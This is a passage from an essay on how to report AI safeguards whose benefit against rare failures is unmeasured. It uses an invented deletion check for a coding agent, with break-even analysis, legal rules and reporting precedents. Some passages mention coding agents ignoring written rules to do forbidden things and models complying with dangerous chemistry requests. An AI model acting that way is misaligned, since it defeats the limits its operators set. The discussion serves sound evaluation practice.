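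It also assumes that teams publish whatever they find. Suppose instead that the checks are useless, that each arm of a team's trial has two failures on average, and that a team publishes only if it sees fewer failures with its check. About 40% of teams would see that by luck. Ten teams that published would together report, on average, about 30 failures without their checks and 11 with them. Pooling these results would make the checks appear to prevent nearly two-thirds of failures, with a p-value of about 0.004.

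In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) object to withholding on different grounds. They argue that it's often proper for a scientist to publish a conclusion that is false, that the total evidence doesn't support and that the scientist doesn't believe. Their main example is William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays consist of pairs of particles, one positive and one negative. The theory was wrong, and most of the evidence was against it even then. In private letters, Bragg described it as only the best model available. But it led to years of useful research, and Bragg won a Nobel Prize in 1915 for related work. Dang and Bright think science needs people to pursue competing ideas this way and would stall if everyone waited until they were sure.

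Dang and Bright propose that a published conclusion should be one the scientist would be justified in believing if the only evidence were the new study, properly done, and the earlier work that the field expects everyone to consult. This rule allows a researcher to publish a strong result that conflicts with other evidence, but the invented team's result is weak. Two failures against none wouldn't justify belief in the benefit even if no other evidence existed, so the rule doesn't allow the team to claim it.

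Dang and Bright also exclude statements that scientists make to policy-makers and the public, which they think should meet a higher standard. AI developers often address researchers, policy-makers and the public in the same document. Many publish their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards to learn how those companies handle practical problems. Customers and regulators can read the same cards, so a developer can't assume that every reader will take a conclusion as a bold conjecture.

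The hardest objection for the team to answer is that people need a best guess. A user must either switch the check on or leave it off, and will rely on some estimate of the benefit even if nobody writes it down. The team has read the transcripts and knows how the check works, so its guess should be better than the user's. Collman and colleagues want AI companies to publish numerical estimates of risk even when the numbers are guesses, and to update them as they learn more. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. In their view, a company that gives no number has still judged the risk but has hidden its judgement from criticism.

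### Publishing the counts without the claim

The team could compromise by publishing the counts, the interval and its reason for switching on the check, without saying that the check reduces failures. If its engineers have an estimate of the benefit, the team could include it and label it as their opinion.

This satisfies Williamson's rule, because the team knows what it counted and why it acted. Other teams can pool the counts, and readers can see that the benefit was tested and that the test was too small. Cotra similarly thinks outside investigators of AI risk should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. She helped write such a report for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code, and she acknowledges that protecting companies' secrets makes complete openness impossible.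 She also describes AI companies' current safety claims as too imprecise to verify or disprove, the same complaint Herley makes about an older field.

The compromise doesn't remove every implied claim. A company that announces a new check on deletions implies that the check helps. The stated reason for switching it on may imply this too. "We added the check to prevent accidental deletions" describes the team's purpose, but a hurried reader will take it as a result. The team can reduce the problem by giving a reason it has verified, such as "the check blocked 188 of 190 staged deletions at ordinary paths", and saying next to it that nobody has measured the effect on real losses.

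An estimate can also lose its label when others repeat it. Suppose three engineers read old transcripts and estimate that the check would stop between 50% and 90% of natural stray deletions. It is accurate to report this as their opinion, and a careful reader can use the range, but a journalist or a salesperson may shorten it to "stops up to 90% of deletions". The experiment with the 300 clinicians suggests that such wording would sway even expert readers. The team can't prevent people from shortening the estimate, but it can make it harder to misquote by putting the number of engineers and the basis for their guess in the same sentence as the figures. It should also record the estimate before the test, so that the result doesn't influence it.

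Douglas's problem also remains, because the counts depend on choices such as whether a cache is a file worth counting. When there are only two failures, publishing a line about each solves most of this problem. A team with thousands of flagged runs can instead publish its definition of a failure and a sample of the borderline cases.

The compromise also doesn't stop useless safeguards from piling up. A team that makes no benefit claim has nothing to retract, so it may keep the check forever without having to defend it. Herley's remedy suggests that the team should also say in advance what would make it remove the check. It might promise to read every block in the log for six months and to drop the check if fewer than a stated number prevented real harm. Readers could hold the team to that promise, which they couldn't do with the engineer's sentence.

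Some readers will still conclude that the check works, or that it does nothing. The counts and the interval at least let them discover the mistake, which they couldn't do if the team published only the engineer's sentence or nothing. This is the main reason to prefer the compromise, although it takes readers more effort than either alternative.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims, stated or implied, before publishing them. Under the commission's 1984 policy statement, a company that says "tests prove" must have the tests. When an advertisement mentions no particular evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits to consumers if it is true, the cost of proof, and the amount of evidence experts would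 consider reasonable. The harm a false claim would do therefore affects how much evidence the law requires, much as Rudner said it should in science.

The FTC applied this rule to an AI product called Workado had advertised as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC, theDETECTOR was only 53% accurate on general writing in independent testing, and its model was suited only to academic work. In August 2025 the FTC finalised a settlement that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them.

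The rule covers most companies that advertise to American consumers, whatever their size, so it would cover the invented team. A company that repeats a research paper's conclusion on its sales page needs a reasonable basis for that conclusion, even though the paper itself isn't normally an advertisement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It forbids "frontier developers" from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models or about how they manage it. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological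 weapon attack. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety policies. Only these larger developers face civil penalties under the law, of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer may be wrong about a safeguard without breaking this part of the law. An estimate published with its basis and uncertainty would probably be easier to defend as reasonable than a flat statement that the safeguard works.

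New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The state's attorney general will be able to sue large frontier developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state law would cover the invented team, which builds on another company's model and is trying to prevent lost files, not catastrophes. The relevant rule is the FTC's. A sales page claiming that the check "stops 96% of accidental deletions" would be hard to defend, because that figure comes from staged deletions.

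## Weighing a known cost against an unknown benefit

The team's counts aren't enough to determine whether a user should leave the check on. A break-even calculation partly avoids this problem, because the user only has to judge whether the check is likely to save more than it costs.

Let c be the cost of the check per task, p the failure rate without it, r the share of failures it prevents, and L the average loss from one failure. The check prevents p × r failures per task on average, and each one would have cost L, so it pays for itself if

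p × r × L > c

or, dividing both sides by p × r,

L > c ÷ (p × r)

The extra 2,400 tokens cost $0.024 per task. If the agent deletes outside files in 0.2% of tasks and the check prevents half of those deletions, the check is worth having for anyone whose average loss from a stray deletion is more than $0.024 ÷ (0.002 × 0.5), or $24.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on a failure rate estimated from two events. Across the failure rate's 95% interval, 0.024% to 0.72%, the threshold falls from about $198 to $7. Uncertainty in the token cost matters far less, moving the threshold only between $17 and $31. Nobody has measured r, so the team should show results for several values of it.

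| Share of failures prevented | Break-even loss if p = 0.024% | If p = 0.2% | If p = 0.72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $990 | $120 | $33 |
| 50% | $198 | $24 | $7 |
| 100% | $99 | $12 | $3 |

At a failure rate of 0.2%, even a perfect check is a waste of money for someone who loses less than $12 per deletion.

These figures include only the cost of tokens. Suppose false blocks also interrupt 8% of tasks, and each costs the user a minute worth $1. That adds 8 cents per task, more than three times the cost of the tokens, and raises the threshold from $24 to $104. Money the team has already spent building the check doesn't belong in c, because switching the check off won't recover it. A team still deciding whether to build a check should include the expected cost of building it, spread over the tasks it expects to run.

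### A decision without a benefit claim

The team could publish this sentence now: "If stray deletions occur in 0.2% of tasks and the check prevents half of them, its token cost is justified when a deletion costs more than $24." The sentence would be true even if the check turned out to be useless, because the prevention rate is only an assumption. Readers can judge for themselves how much a deletion would cost them and how well the check works.

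Two users might reach opposite decisions from it. The first backs up every file hourly and would need ten minutes, worth about $10, to restore a deleted folder. At a failure rate of 0.2%, stray deletions cost this user an average of 2 cents per task. The check costs more than that, so it isn't worth having. If the rate were really 0.72%, the check would have to prevent a third of the deletions to cover its cost.

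The second user has no backup and would lose work worth $2,000. At a deletion rate of 0.2%, the check needs to prevent only 0.6% of deletions to cover its cost, and at the bottom of the interval, only 5%. This user can sensibly leave the check on without waiting for a better test, as long as it doesn't make deletions more common. The team's counts alone can't rule out an increase, but the staged deletions make one fairly implausible.

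### Air marshals and cockpit doors

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States hardened the cockpit doors of its airliners and expanded the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights. Hijackings are too rare to measure the marshals' effect by comparing flights with and without them. In 2008 Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, compared the two measures using their known costs and estimates of how much each reduced the risk. Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) gives the costs and risk reductions, and the Star Tribune's *America's sky police should be asked to stand down* gives the cost per life saved.

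| | Hardened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $40 million | $900 million |
| Estimated reduction in risk | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

Safety regulators commonly aimed to spend between $1 million and $10 million per life saved, so the doors passed easily and the marshals failed.

The table implies an assumption of 300 deaths a year. At $800,000 per life saved, $40 million saves 50 lives a year, which is 16.67% of 300. That total is roughly equivalent to one attack on the scale of 2001 every ten years. The percentages are a sixth and a sixtieth, which suggests they came from a judgement about how to divide the credit among several layers of security.

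A reader who distrusts those percentages can instead work out what share of the deaths each measure would have to prevent to justify its cost. At $10 million per life, preventing all 300 deaths would be worth $3 billion a year. The marshals cost $900 million, so they would have to prevent 30% of the deaths, which is 18 times the estimate. The doors would have to prevent only 1.3%. If the estimate of 1.67% is right, the marshals would be worth their cost only if there were nearly two attacks like those of 2001 every year. The conclusion about the marshals therefore holds even if the estimates are quite far off.

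The 2008 comparison counted only lives. Including destroyed buildings and lost business would make both measures look better. Stewart and Mueller (2013) reassessed the marshals in *Terrorism Risks and Cost‐Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, using a fuller account of losses and of the other security layers. According to the Mershon Center, a research centre at Ohio State University, their later book puts the marshals' risk reduction at 0.2%, an eighth of the first estimate. Mueller has written that a dollar spent on the service generally yields less than 10 cents of benefit. The size of the revision shows that the first estimate was not very firm, although the lower figure strengthens the original conclusion.

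Critics of that conclusion have two better arguments. First, much of the evidence about the marshals is secret. The Star Tribune article, which argues for cutting the service, concedes that it is unclear how far the marshals reduce the risk. Second, people may want to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. A later analysis that allowed for this found a 48% chance that a very risk-averse decision-maker would prefer to keep the marshals even if the chance of an attack was only 1% a year, though few government agencies are that cautious about anything else. An opinion piece in Police Magazine relies only on the size of the loss, citing the "blood, tears, and treasure" lost in the 2001 attacks, but that reasoning would justify almost any measure against hijacking, whether or not it worked.

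The comparison also shows why p has to be the failure rate that remains after other safeguards. The marshals should get credit only for hijackings that the doors would not have stopped. Similarly, if a coding agent already runs in a sandbox that prevents nine in ten stray deletions, the check can reduce only the remaining rate of 0.02%, and the break-even loss rises from $24 to $240.

### Threshold analysis in US regulation

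American regulators have a formal version of this method. Circular A-4 is guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, on how agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. When an agency can't put a value on an important benefit, OMB recommends a threshold analysis, in which the agency works out how large that benefit must be for the rule to be worth its cost. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) calls this method "breakeven analysis" and presents it as an aid to what is ultimately a value judgement by the president and his appointees. OMB also treats it as one aid among several, but some legal scholars would let it decide nearly every case where the numbers are incomplete.

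The 2003 version of the circular is in force. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but an executive order published in the Federal Register (2025) required OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the one dated 17 September 2003. The White House list of OMB memoranda dates the reinstatement to 12 February 2025 and includes no later memorandum on the circular up to 24 June 2026. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, considers the older text still useful, although he thinks it needed updating. The change makes little difference here, because the 2003 text already recommends threshold analysis.

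Without a threshold, an agency can use unquantified benefits to defend almost any cost. Sunstein (2024) discusses a Department of Transportation rule to improve drivers' rear view. To explain why it went ahead, the department cited several benefits it hadn't quantified. The rule would protect very young children, spare some parents the anguish of having run over their own child, and make parking easier. These benefits are real, and the standard value of about $9 million per life may well be too low to reflect them. But readers can't judge whether they justify the rule until they know how much the benefits would have to be worth.

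The opposite mistake is to leave the benefit out and let readers assume it is zero. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting dollar values on the illness and death avoided by certain air-pollution controls, because it thought the figures conveyed too much certainty. It said it would still report the reductions in emissions. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a *New York Times* headline said the agency now valued human life at "Zero Dollars". Mondaq's article argues that much of the criticism is overblown, since the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. Still, the agency could have conveyed the uncertainty without suggesting a value of zero by reporting how much each ton of avoided pollution would need to be worth to justify the controls'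 cost.

### When users reasonably say no

Herley (2009) applied similar reasoning to ordinary computer users in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that people behave rationally when they choose weak passwords and ignore warnings, because following security advice takes effort every day while its benefit is "largely speculative or moot". Security experts often call these people lazy.

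Herley's argument doesn't require measuring the benefit, because advice can't save more than the total harm it is meant to prevent. Using that total as the benefit amounts to setting r at 100% in the formula. He calculated that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses to avoid phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. The advice would therefore cost more than it saved even if it prevented every loss.

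A safeguard is hard to justify when everyone bears its cost and few people suffer the harm it prevents. A minute a day is about six hours a year. If the harm strikes one user in 10,000 each year, even perfect protection takes 60,000 hours of effort to save one victim. That is about 30 years of full-time work, which is more than most online accounts are worth. In *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), Herley accepts that a strong password is harder to guess but says it's unclear whether this benefit exceeds the cost.

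The main reply is that some of the losses fall on other people. A criminal who takes over someone's computer may use it to attack strangers, and the computer's owner has no financial reason to count the strangers' losses. Economists call such effects externalities, and Cordes lists them among the traditional justifications for regulation. (In Herley's title, the word means the indirect costs that security advice imposes on users.) The coding agent could also harm people other than its user. Suppose a stray deletion on a shared drive costs the user $10 and the user's colleagues $200. At a failure rate of 0.2%, a check that prevents half of these deletions saves the user 1 cent per task, so the user would switch it off. It saves the whole group 21 cents per task, so their employer could reasonably insist on keeping it.

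This reply is a good reason to include everyone's losses in L, but it doesn't show that a safeguard works. It also doesn't justify the advice about web addresses, because Herley had already compared the cost with all phishing losses, whoever bore them. An employer who makes the check compulsory should count everyone's costs too, including the time its staff lose to false blocks.

### What another test is worth

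The team could reduce the uncertainty by running a larger test. Excluding staff time, adding one task to each arm costs 82.4 cents in total. A test with 4,000 tasks per arm, enough to detect a perfect check, would therefore cost about $3,300. Detecting a check that halves failures would take 23,500 tasks per arm and cost about $19,400.

A test is worth buying only if its result could change what the team does. Suppose a deletion costs $100, and the engineers think there is an 80% chance that the check halves failures and a 20% chance that it does nothing. Their expected gain from switching it on is

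0.8 × (0.002 × 0.5 × $100) − $0.024 = $0.056 per task

so they would switch it on without another test. The test can help them only by revealing that the check is useless, which would save 2.4 cents on every later task. Since they give this a 20% chance, a test that never made mistakes would be worth about half a cent per task. At that rate, the $19,400 test pays for itself after about 4 million tasks. A company that runs a million tasks a month would reach this number in four months, but one that runs 20,000 would need almost 17 years.

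The $3,300 test is probably not good value. It has only a 13% chance of detecting a check that halves failures, so the engineers would have little reason to switch the check off if the test found nothing. This cheaper test makes sense mainly for a team that expects its check to stop nearly every stray deletion and would abandon it if it didn't.

It may take less work to study a different unknown, the size of users' losses. A few days spent asking fifty users whether they have backups, and what their last lost file cost them, could show that most of them would lose far more or far less than the break-even amount. In a decision tree from DJSIR, the jobs and industry department of the Australian state of Victoria, analysts who lack dollar values check whether they can collect more information in the time and budget available. The tree also lists break-even analysis as one alternative to a full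 comparison of costs and benefits.

If a safeguard is cheap, easy to remove and aimed at a serious loss, the team can usually deploy it first and measure it in use. The team could switch the check on for a random half of live tasks. Users were going to run those tasks anyway, so the only extra computing is the check itself. But failures would delete real files. With 23,500 tasks in each half, a check that halves failures would leave roughly two dozen more deletions in the unprotected half. At $100 each, that is about $2,400, much less than the separate test would cost, but the loss would fall on users. They should agree to take part, and nobody with irreplaceable files should be in the unprotected half.

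Testing should come first if the safeguard could itself do serious damage, for instance by stopping an overnight job halfway through a database update. The same applies if it would be hard to withdraw later because customers had written it into their contracts or stopped making their own backups.

### Where the calculation misleads

The loss L is an average, and people are bad at guessing averages when a few cases are much worse than the rest. Suppose 95 of every 100 stray deletions cost $5 and the other five cost $2,000. The average is about $105, well above the $24 threshold. A user who thinks only of a typical deletion will put the loss at $5 and switch off a check that may well be worth having. Estimates based on incident reports will be too high, because people rarely report small losses.

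Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a person or company can't recover from. Suppose a safeguard costs $1,000 a year and removes a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $900,000. The expected saving is $900 a year, so the safeguard fails the break-even test. A small firm might reasonably buy it anyway if the loss would bankrupt it, for the same reason that people insure their houses. The break-even test assumes that good years offset bad ones, which can't happen if the firm closes after the loss.

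The calculation stops being useful when the potential catastrophe is large enough. If a failure would cost $1 billion and a safeguard prevents just 1% of such failures, a cost of $0.024 per task is justified at any failure rate above about one in 400 million tasks. No affordable test could determine whether the true rate is above that. Nearly every safeguard would seem justified, including many that contradict each other. The decision then has to rest on arguments about how the failure could happen and whether the safeguard would interrupt it.

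Finally, a team can choose its threshold to flatter its product. The table at the start of this section gives break-even losses from $3 to $990, all correctly calculated from the same test. A salesperson could quote the $3 and leave out that it assumes a perfect check and the highest plausible failure rate. The team could also assume a loss of $1,000 and announce that the check "only has to prevent 1.2% of deletions", which sounds easy, without showing that it does. The best protection is to choose the assumed values before calculating the threshold, publish the whole table, and give c and p separately so that readers can put in their own loss.

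## Writing the report

Users need more than a break-even table, so a full report has nine parts. The team should keep them in order because many people stop reading early. The measurements come first so that readers see them before the team's argument for its check. A completed report for the invented check follows.

| Part | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Failure targeted | The agent deletes something outside the workspace that the user did not ask it to delete. We compare the disk before and after each task and count any such deletion, including temporary files. |
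| Change made | We added a check that runs before each deletion and blocks it if the target is outside the workspace. The model, the prompts and the 1,000 tasks stayed the same. We alternated runs with and without the check. |
| Cost | 2,400 extra tokens per task (95% interval 1,660 to 3,140), or about 2.4 cents. False blocks in 80 of 1,000 tasks (8%; 6% to 10%). 802 tasks completed instead of 810 (a change of −2.7 to +1.1 percentage points). Up to 20 person-weeks to build. We did not measure delay. |
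| Failure counts | Without the check, 2 in 1,000 tasks (0.2%; 0.02% to 0.72%). With it, 0 in 1,000 (0% to 0.37%). One deletion removed a folder of notes, the other a cache that the software rebuilds. |
| Smallest detectable effect | This test could reliably detect even a perfect check only if the agent failed in at least 0.8% of tasks without it. To detect a check that halves a failure rate of 0.2%, we would need about 25,500 tasks per arm. |
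| Indirect evidence | The check blocked 188 of 190 staged deletions at ordinary paths and 4 of 10 through links. When we replayed the two deletions above, it blocked both. We do not know how closely the staged deletions resemble accidental ones. |
| Not claimed | We do not claim that the check reduces the number of files users lose, or that it fails to. |
| Reason for deploying | Many of our users have no backup. If stray deletions occur in 0.2% of tasks and the check prevents half of them, it is worth having when a deletion costs more than $104. That counts tokens, plus $1 of the user's time for each task with a false block. Users can switch the check off. |
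| What would change our decision | We will read every block from the first 20,000 live tasks and publish the results by 31 March 2027. If the check prevented fewer than five losses of files that users needed, we will remove it. |

The cost entry admits that nobody measured delay. If the team had left delay out, many readers would assume there was none.

The team reports the smallest detectable effect as a failure rate of 0.8%, the rate at which its test would probably have detected a perfect check. This figure depends only on the number of tasks and the statistical test. The team could instead have reported the test's power against a perfect check, but that also depends on the true failure rate, which is estimated from only two failures. The power would be 1.7% if the true rate is 0.2%, and about 72% if it is 0.72%, the top of the interval.

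The limit of five in the last entry comes from the break-even calculation. Tokens and false blocks together cost 10.4 cents per task, or $2,080 over 20,000 tasks. If losing a needed file costs $500 on average, the check must prevent at least five losses to cover that. The team should also work out how often the rule would lead to the wrong decision. If the check prevents ten such losses per 20,000 tasks on average, there is only a 3% chance that the team will see fewer than five and remove a useful check. If it prevents two on average, there is a 95% chance that the team will remove it. Engineers who didn't build the check should read the log, since they have less reason to assume that every block prevented a serious loss.

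### Sentences that mislead

The team could defend some of the faulty sentences below as literally true, but each would lead readers to believe something the data don't support.

| Faulty sentence | What readers will believe | Sound sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "The check eliminated deletions outside the workspace." | The check caused the fall, and such deletions can't happen any more. | "We saw two such deletions in 1,000 tasks without the check and none in 1,000 with it. A useless check would split two failures this way one time in four." |
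| "We found no evidence of benefit." | A fair test found that the check doesn't work. | "Our test was too small to show whether the check prevents deletions." |
| "The check reduces risk at low cost." | The team measured both the benefit and the cost, and the cost is low for everyone. | "The check adds about 6% to token use and wrongly interrupts about 8% of tasks. We have not established whether it reduces lost files." |
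| "The check is designed to prevent accidental deletions." | The check prevents accidental deletions. | "The check blocked 188 of 190 staged deletions at ordinary paths and 4 of 10 through links. Its effect on real losses is unknown." |

A user who reads "eliminated" and believes it may reasonably stop making backups. "No evidence of benefit" understates the evidence, because the staged deletions provide some.

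The problem with "reduces risk at low cost" is hard to spot, because only the cost was measured. A reader who checks the token figure and finds it correct will probably trust the claim about risk as well. Whether the cost is "low" also depends on the reader. Someone who backs up every hour would spend more on the check than it could save.

"Designed to prevent" is probably the most common of the four, because nobody can call it false. The free smoke alarms in the London trial were also designed to prevent injuries, but they did not measurably reduce them.

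The word "safeguard" implies a benefit, so the team should call its measure a "deletion check" in the report's title. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that compare people given access to AI with others, criticises the term "uplift" because it implies an improvement, when a treatment effect can be positive, negative or zero. For each of the paper's five principles, an appendix sets out which conclusions a study can and can't support, with examples of suitable wording.

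### Titles and summaries

Qualifications usually disappear when somebody shortens the text. In the medical trials that Boutron and colleagues examined, spin was twice as common in the abstracts' conclusions as in the main texts' results. A team can prevent some of this by writing the short versions itself before the marketing department does.

A bad title for the invented report would be "A simple check that stops coding agents deleting your files". A better one is "Cost of a deletion check for a coding agent, with an inconclusive test of its benefit". It's duller, but someone who reads nothing else will come away with the right idea. The summary might read:

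"The check adds about 6% to token use and wrongly interrupts about 8% of tasks. We saw two stray deletions in 1,000 tasks without it and none in 1,000 with it. These numbers are too small to show whether the check prevents any. We have switched it on because it blocked most staged deletions, and we will decide by 31 March 2027 whether to keep it."

The second sentence contains both the counts and the warning, so a journalist who copies that sentence gets both. The team can test the summary by giving it to a colleague who knows nothing about the project and asking whether the check prevents deletions. If the colleague says yes, the summary needs rewriting. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends stating in the abstract whether a study aimed to show that one option is better than, no worse than, or equivalent to another. Stating this for the token count and task success would tell readers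 which margin the team had in mind.

Even careful researchers can choose a title that claims more than their results show. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether a page of written rules keeps coding agents from doing forbidden things, such as calling a service that the instructions say not to use. The study had too few runs to reach a verdict at any of the four boundaries it tested. At three of them, a mistake in the script that launched the runs also ruled out part of the planned comparison. The abstract reports the mistake and limits its conclusion to what the study could measure. There is a good argument for the title's claim, since a text file can't physically block a request, but a reader who sees only the title will assume that the experiment established the claim.

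### How road engineers report unknown effects

The *Highway Safety Manual*, which the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials first published in 2010, includes road treatments even when their effects on crashes are unknown. For many treatments, it gives a crash modification factor, which an engineer multiplies by the expected number of crashes. A factor of 0.80 means 20% fewer crashes, and 1.10 means 10% more. If the evidence is too weak to support a factor, the manual lists the treatment in an appendix. The appendices separate treatments that show some trend in crashes or driver behaviour from those with unknown crash effects. An engineer who looks up a treatment in the second group learns that its effect is unknown, which is more useful than finding no entry.

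The manual also shows how precise each factor is. It prints the most reliable factors, those with a standard error of 0.1 or less, in bold and less precise ones in italics. With a standard error of 0.1, a factor of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 1.00. The manual adds a warning footnote if the data are consistent with both an increase and a decrease in crashes.

Few AI safeguards against rare failures would qualify for bold type. To reach a standard error of 0.1 for a check that halves failures, the team would need to observe about 75 failures without the check and 37 with it. If 0.2% of tasks fail without the check, that takes about 37,500 tasks per arm. The invented check belongs on the list of unknown effects.

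The Crash Modification Factors Clearinghouse, an online database funded by the Federal Highway Administration, accepts many more estimates and gives each a star rating for the quality of its evidence. Its original rating system used five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Best rating | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 2 | A randomised experiment, or a rigorous comparison with a reference group | A simple before-and-after comparison |
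| Sample size | 2 | Large, with several years of data and varied sites | Small, with similar sites |
| Standard error | 1 | Small compared with the factor | Large, with an interval that includes no effect |
| Potential bias | 1 | The study controls for all known sources, such as regression to the mean | The study controls for none |
| Data source | 1 | Several states with different geography | One local area |

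On each criterion, a study scored two points for the best rating, one for a middling rating and none for the worst, multiplied by the criterion's weight. The maximum of 14 points earned five stars, 11 to 13 earned four, 7 to 10 earned three, and 3 to 6 earned two. The Clearinghouse has since adopted a more detailed points system.

The invented team's test might score four points for its design, because it ran the same tasks in both arms, and one for controlling some sources of bias. It would probably score nothing for sample size, since there were only two failures, and nothing for its standard error or data source. That makes five points and two stars, which is generous for a test that could hardly have detected the effect of even a perfect check, because the system gives so much weight to design. An AI version would need to show the interval next to the stars and explain that the stars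 rate the study, not the treatment, since a five-star estimate can show that a treatment causes crashes.

### Rare events in medical trials

In most drug trials, the benefit is common enough to measure and the serious harms are rare. The invented team can measure its safeguard's cost but not its benefit, because the failures it is meant to prevent are rare. The medical rules for reporting rare harms therefore apply to the team's failure counts. The current rules are in *CONSORT Harms 2022* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), which modifies 13 items on the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials and adds three.

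Under one new item, researchers should report zero events if they observed no harms. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the researchers found no harms or didn't look for any. Under another new item, researchers should explain why they left any measured outcomes out of the report and say where readers can find the data. They should also define each harm, explain how and when they looked for it, and give the number of participants analysed in each group.

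The guideline recommends giving both absolute and relative effects, which matters a lot when events are rare. The invented team's failures fell by 100%, or by two per 1,000 tasks. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the benefit sound large, and a reader needs the second to calculate whether the check is worth its cost.

The original 2004 version of the guideline also listed bad habits in reporting harms, including writing that a drug was "generally well tolerated" without giving numbers, and reporting only harms above some frequency, such as 3% of patients. A developer might use a similar cut-off to keep a table short, listing only the kinds of failure seen in at least 1% of runs. That rule would have left both of the invented team's deletions out of the table, even though they were the reason for building the check.

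None of these rules makes two failures more informative, but they make it easier to pool the results of many small tests later.

### What AI guidance asks for

Reporting practice in AI is less settled. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviews studies of the fairness of AI systems used in hiring, checking how closely their methods and reporting follow the standards of risk analysis. It also proposes a standard report card for the results of AI evaluations. Several organisations have published guidance that bears on safeguards, but each wrote it for a different purpose.

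STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how the largest AI companies build and assess safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) gives general advice on reporting tests of AI. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models.

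Cost gets the least attention in this guidance. In a discussion of future research, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that filters that catch more harmful requests often refuse harmless ones and slow down answers. But in its chapter on assessing safeguards, it doesn't ask developers to report either effect. Bowen and colleagues don't mention cost. A company could follow all of this guidance closely and never publish a false-block rate. *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, sorts 831 safeguards from 13 earlier frameworks into 23 categories, none of which covers a safeguard's cost to users.

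Most of the guidance does cover the benefit. The Frontier Model Forum considers it important that developers verify that safeguards reduce risk to acceptable levels under realistic conditions. It adds that some developers have begun to model how much their safeguards reduce risk compared with having none. Bowen and colleagues ask for results from both before and after safeguards are applied, because a model can look safe simply by being incapable. If only the results after safeguards are available, nobody can tell whether the safeguards would work on a more capable successor.

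They illustrated this with four models released by early 2025. GPT-4o scored 70% to 75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge and complied with half of the dangerous requests built from the test questions. OpenAI's o1 scored about the same but complied with fewer than 15% of the requests. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the knowledge test as a substitute. They called their risk thresholds arbitrary. Following their advice, the invented team would publish both columns of the failure table.

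Besides a comparison, the Code of Practice requires developers to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The description of those conditions resembles the last part of the invented team's report. METR (2025) based a template for company safety frameworks mainly on the Code's safety chapter and gave the effectiveness of safeguards its own heading. The template isn't a substitute for the Code and may not follow it fully. The Code also covers models that a company uses only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) explains that the Code and the two state laws in California and New York require reports on the safeguards for such use and the risk that remains.

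The Canadian advice is the clearest on uncertainty. It proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better. STREAM also calls for measures of uncertainty, and for a statement of what results would have overturned the developer's conclusion. The Canadian advice also calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which the nine parts above don't cover. The invented team built the check it tested, and should say so in the second entry.

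| Guidance | Cost | Benefit | Uncertainty | Accepts a report of cost alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Not requested | Asks which safeguards were active during the test | Requested | Outside its scope |
| Frontier Model Forum | Mentioned, but not as something to report | Developers should verify that risk falls to an acceptable level | Suggests testing which assumptions matter most | No |
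| Bowen and colleagues | Not requested | Results before and after safeguards | Not requested | No |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Not requested by name | Only if the evaluation is about benefit | Intervals for almost all evaluations | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Not requested | A justification that the remaining risk is acceptable | Safety margins, and when the justification would fail | No |

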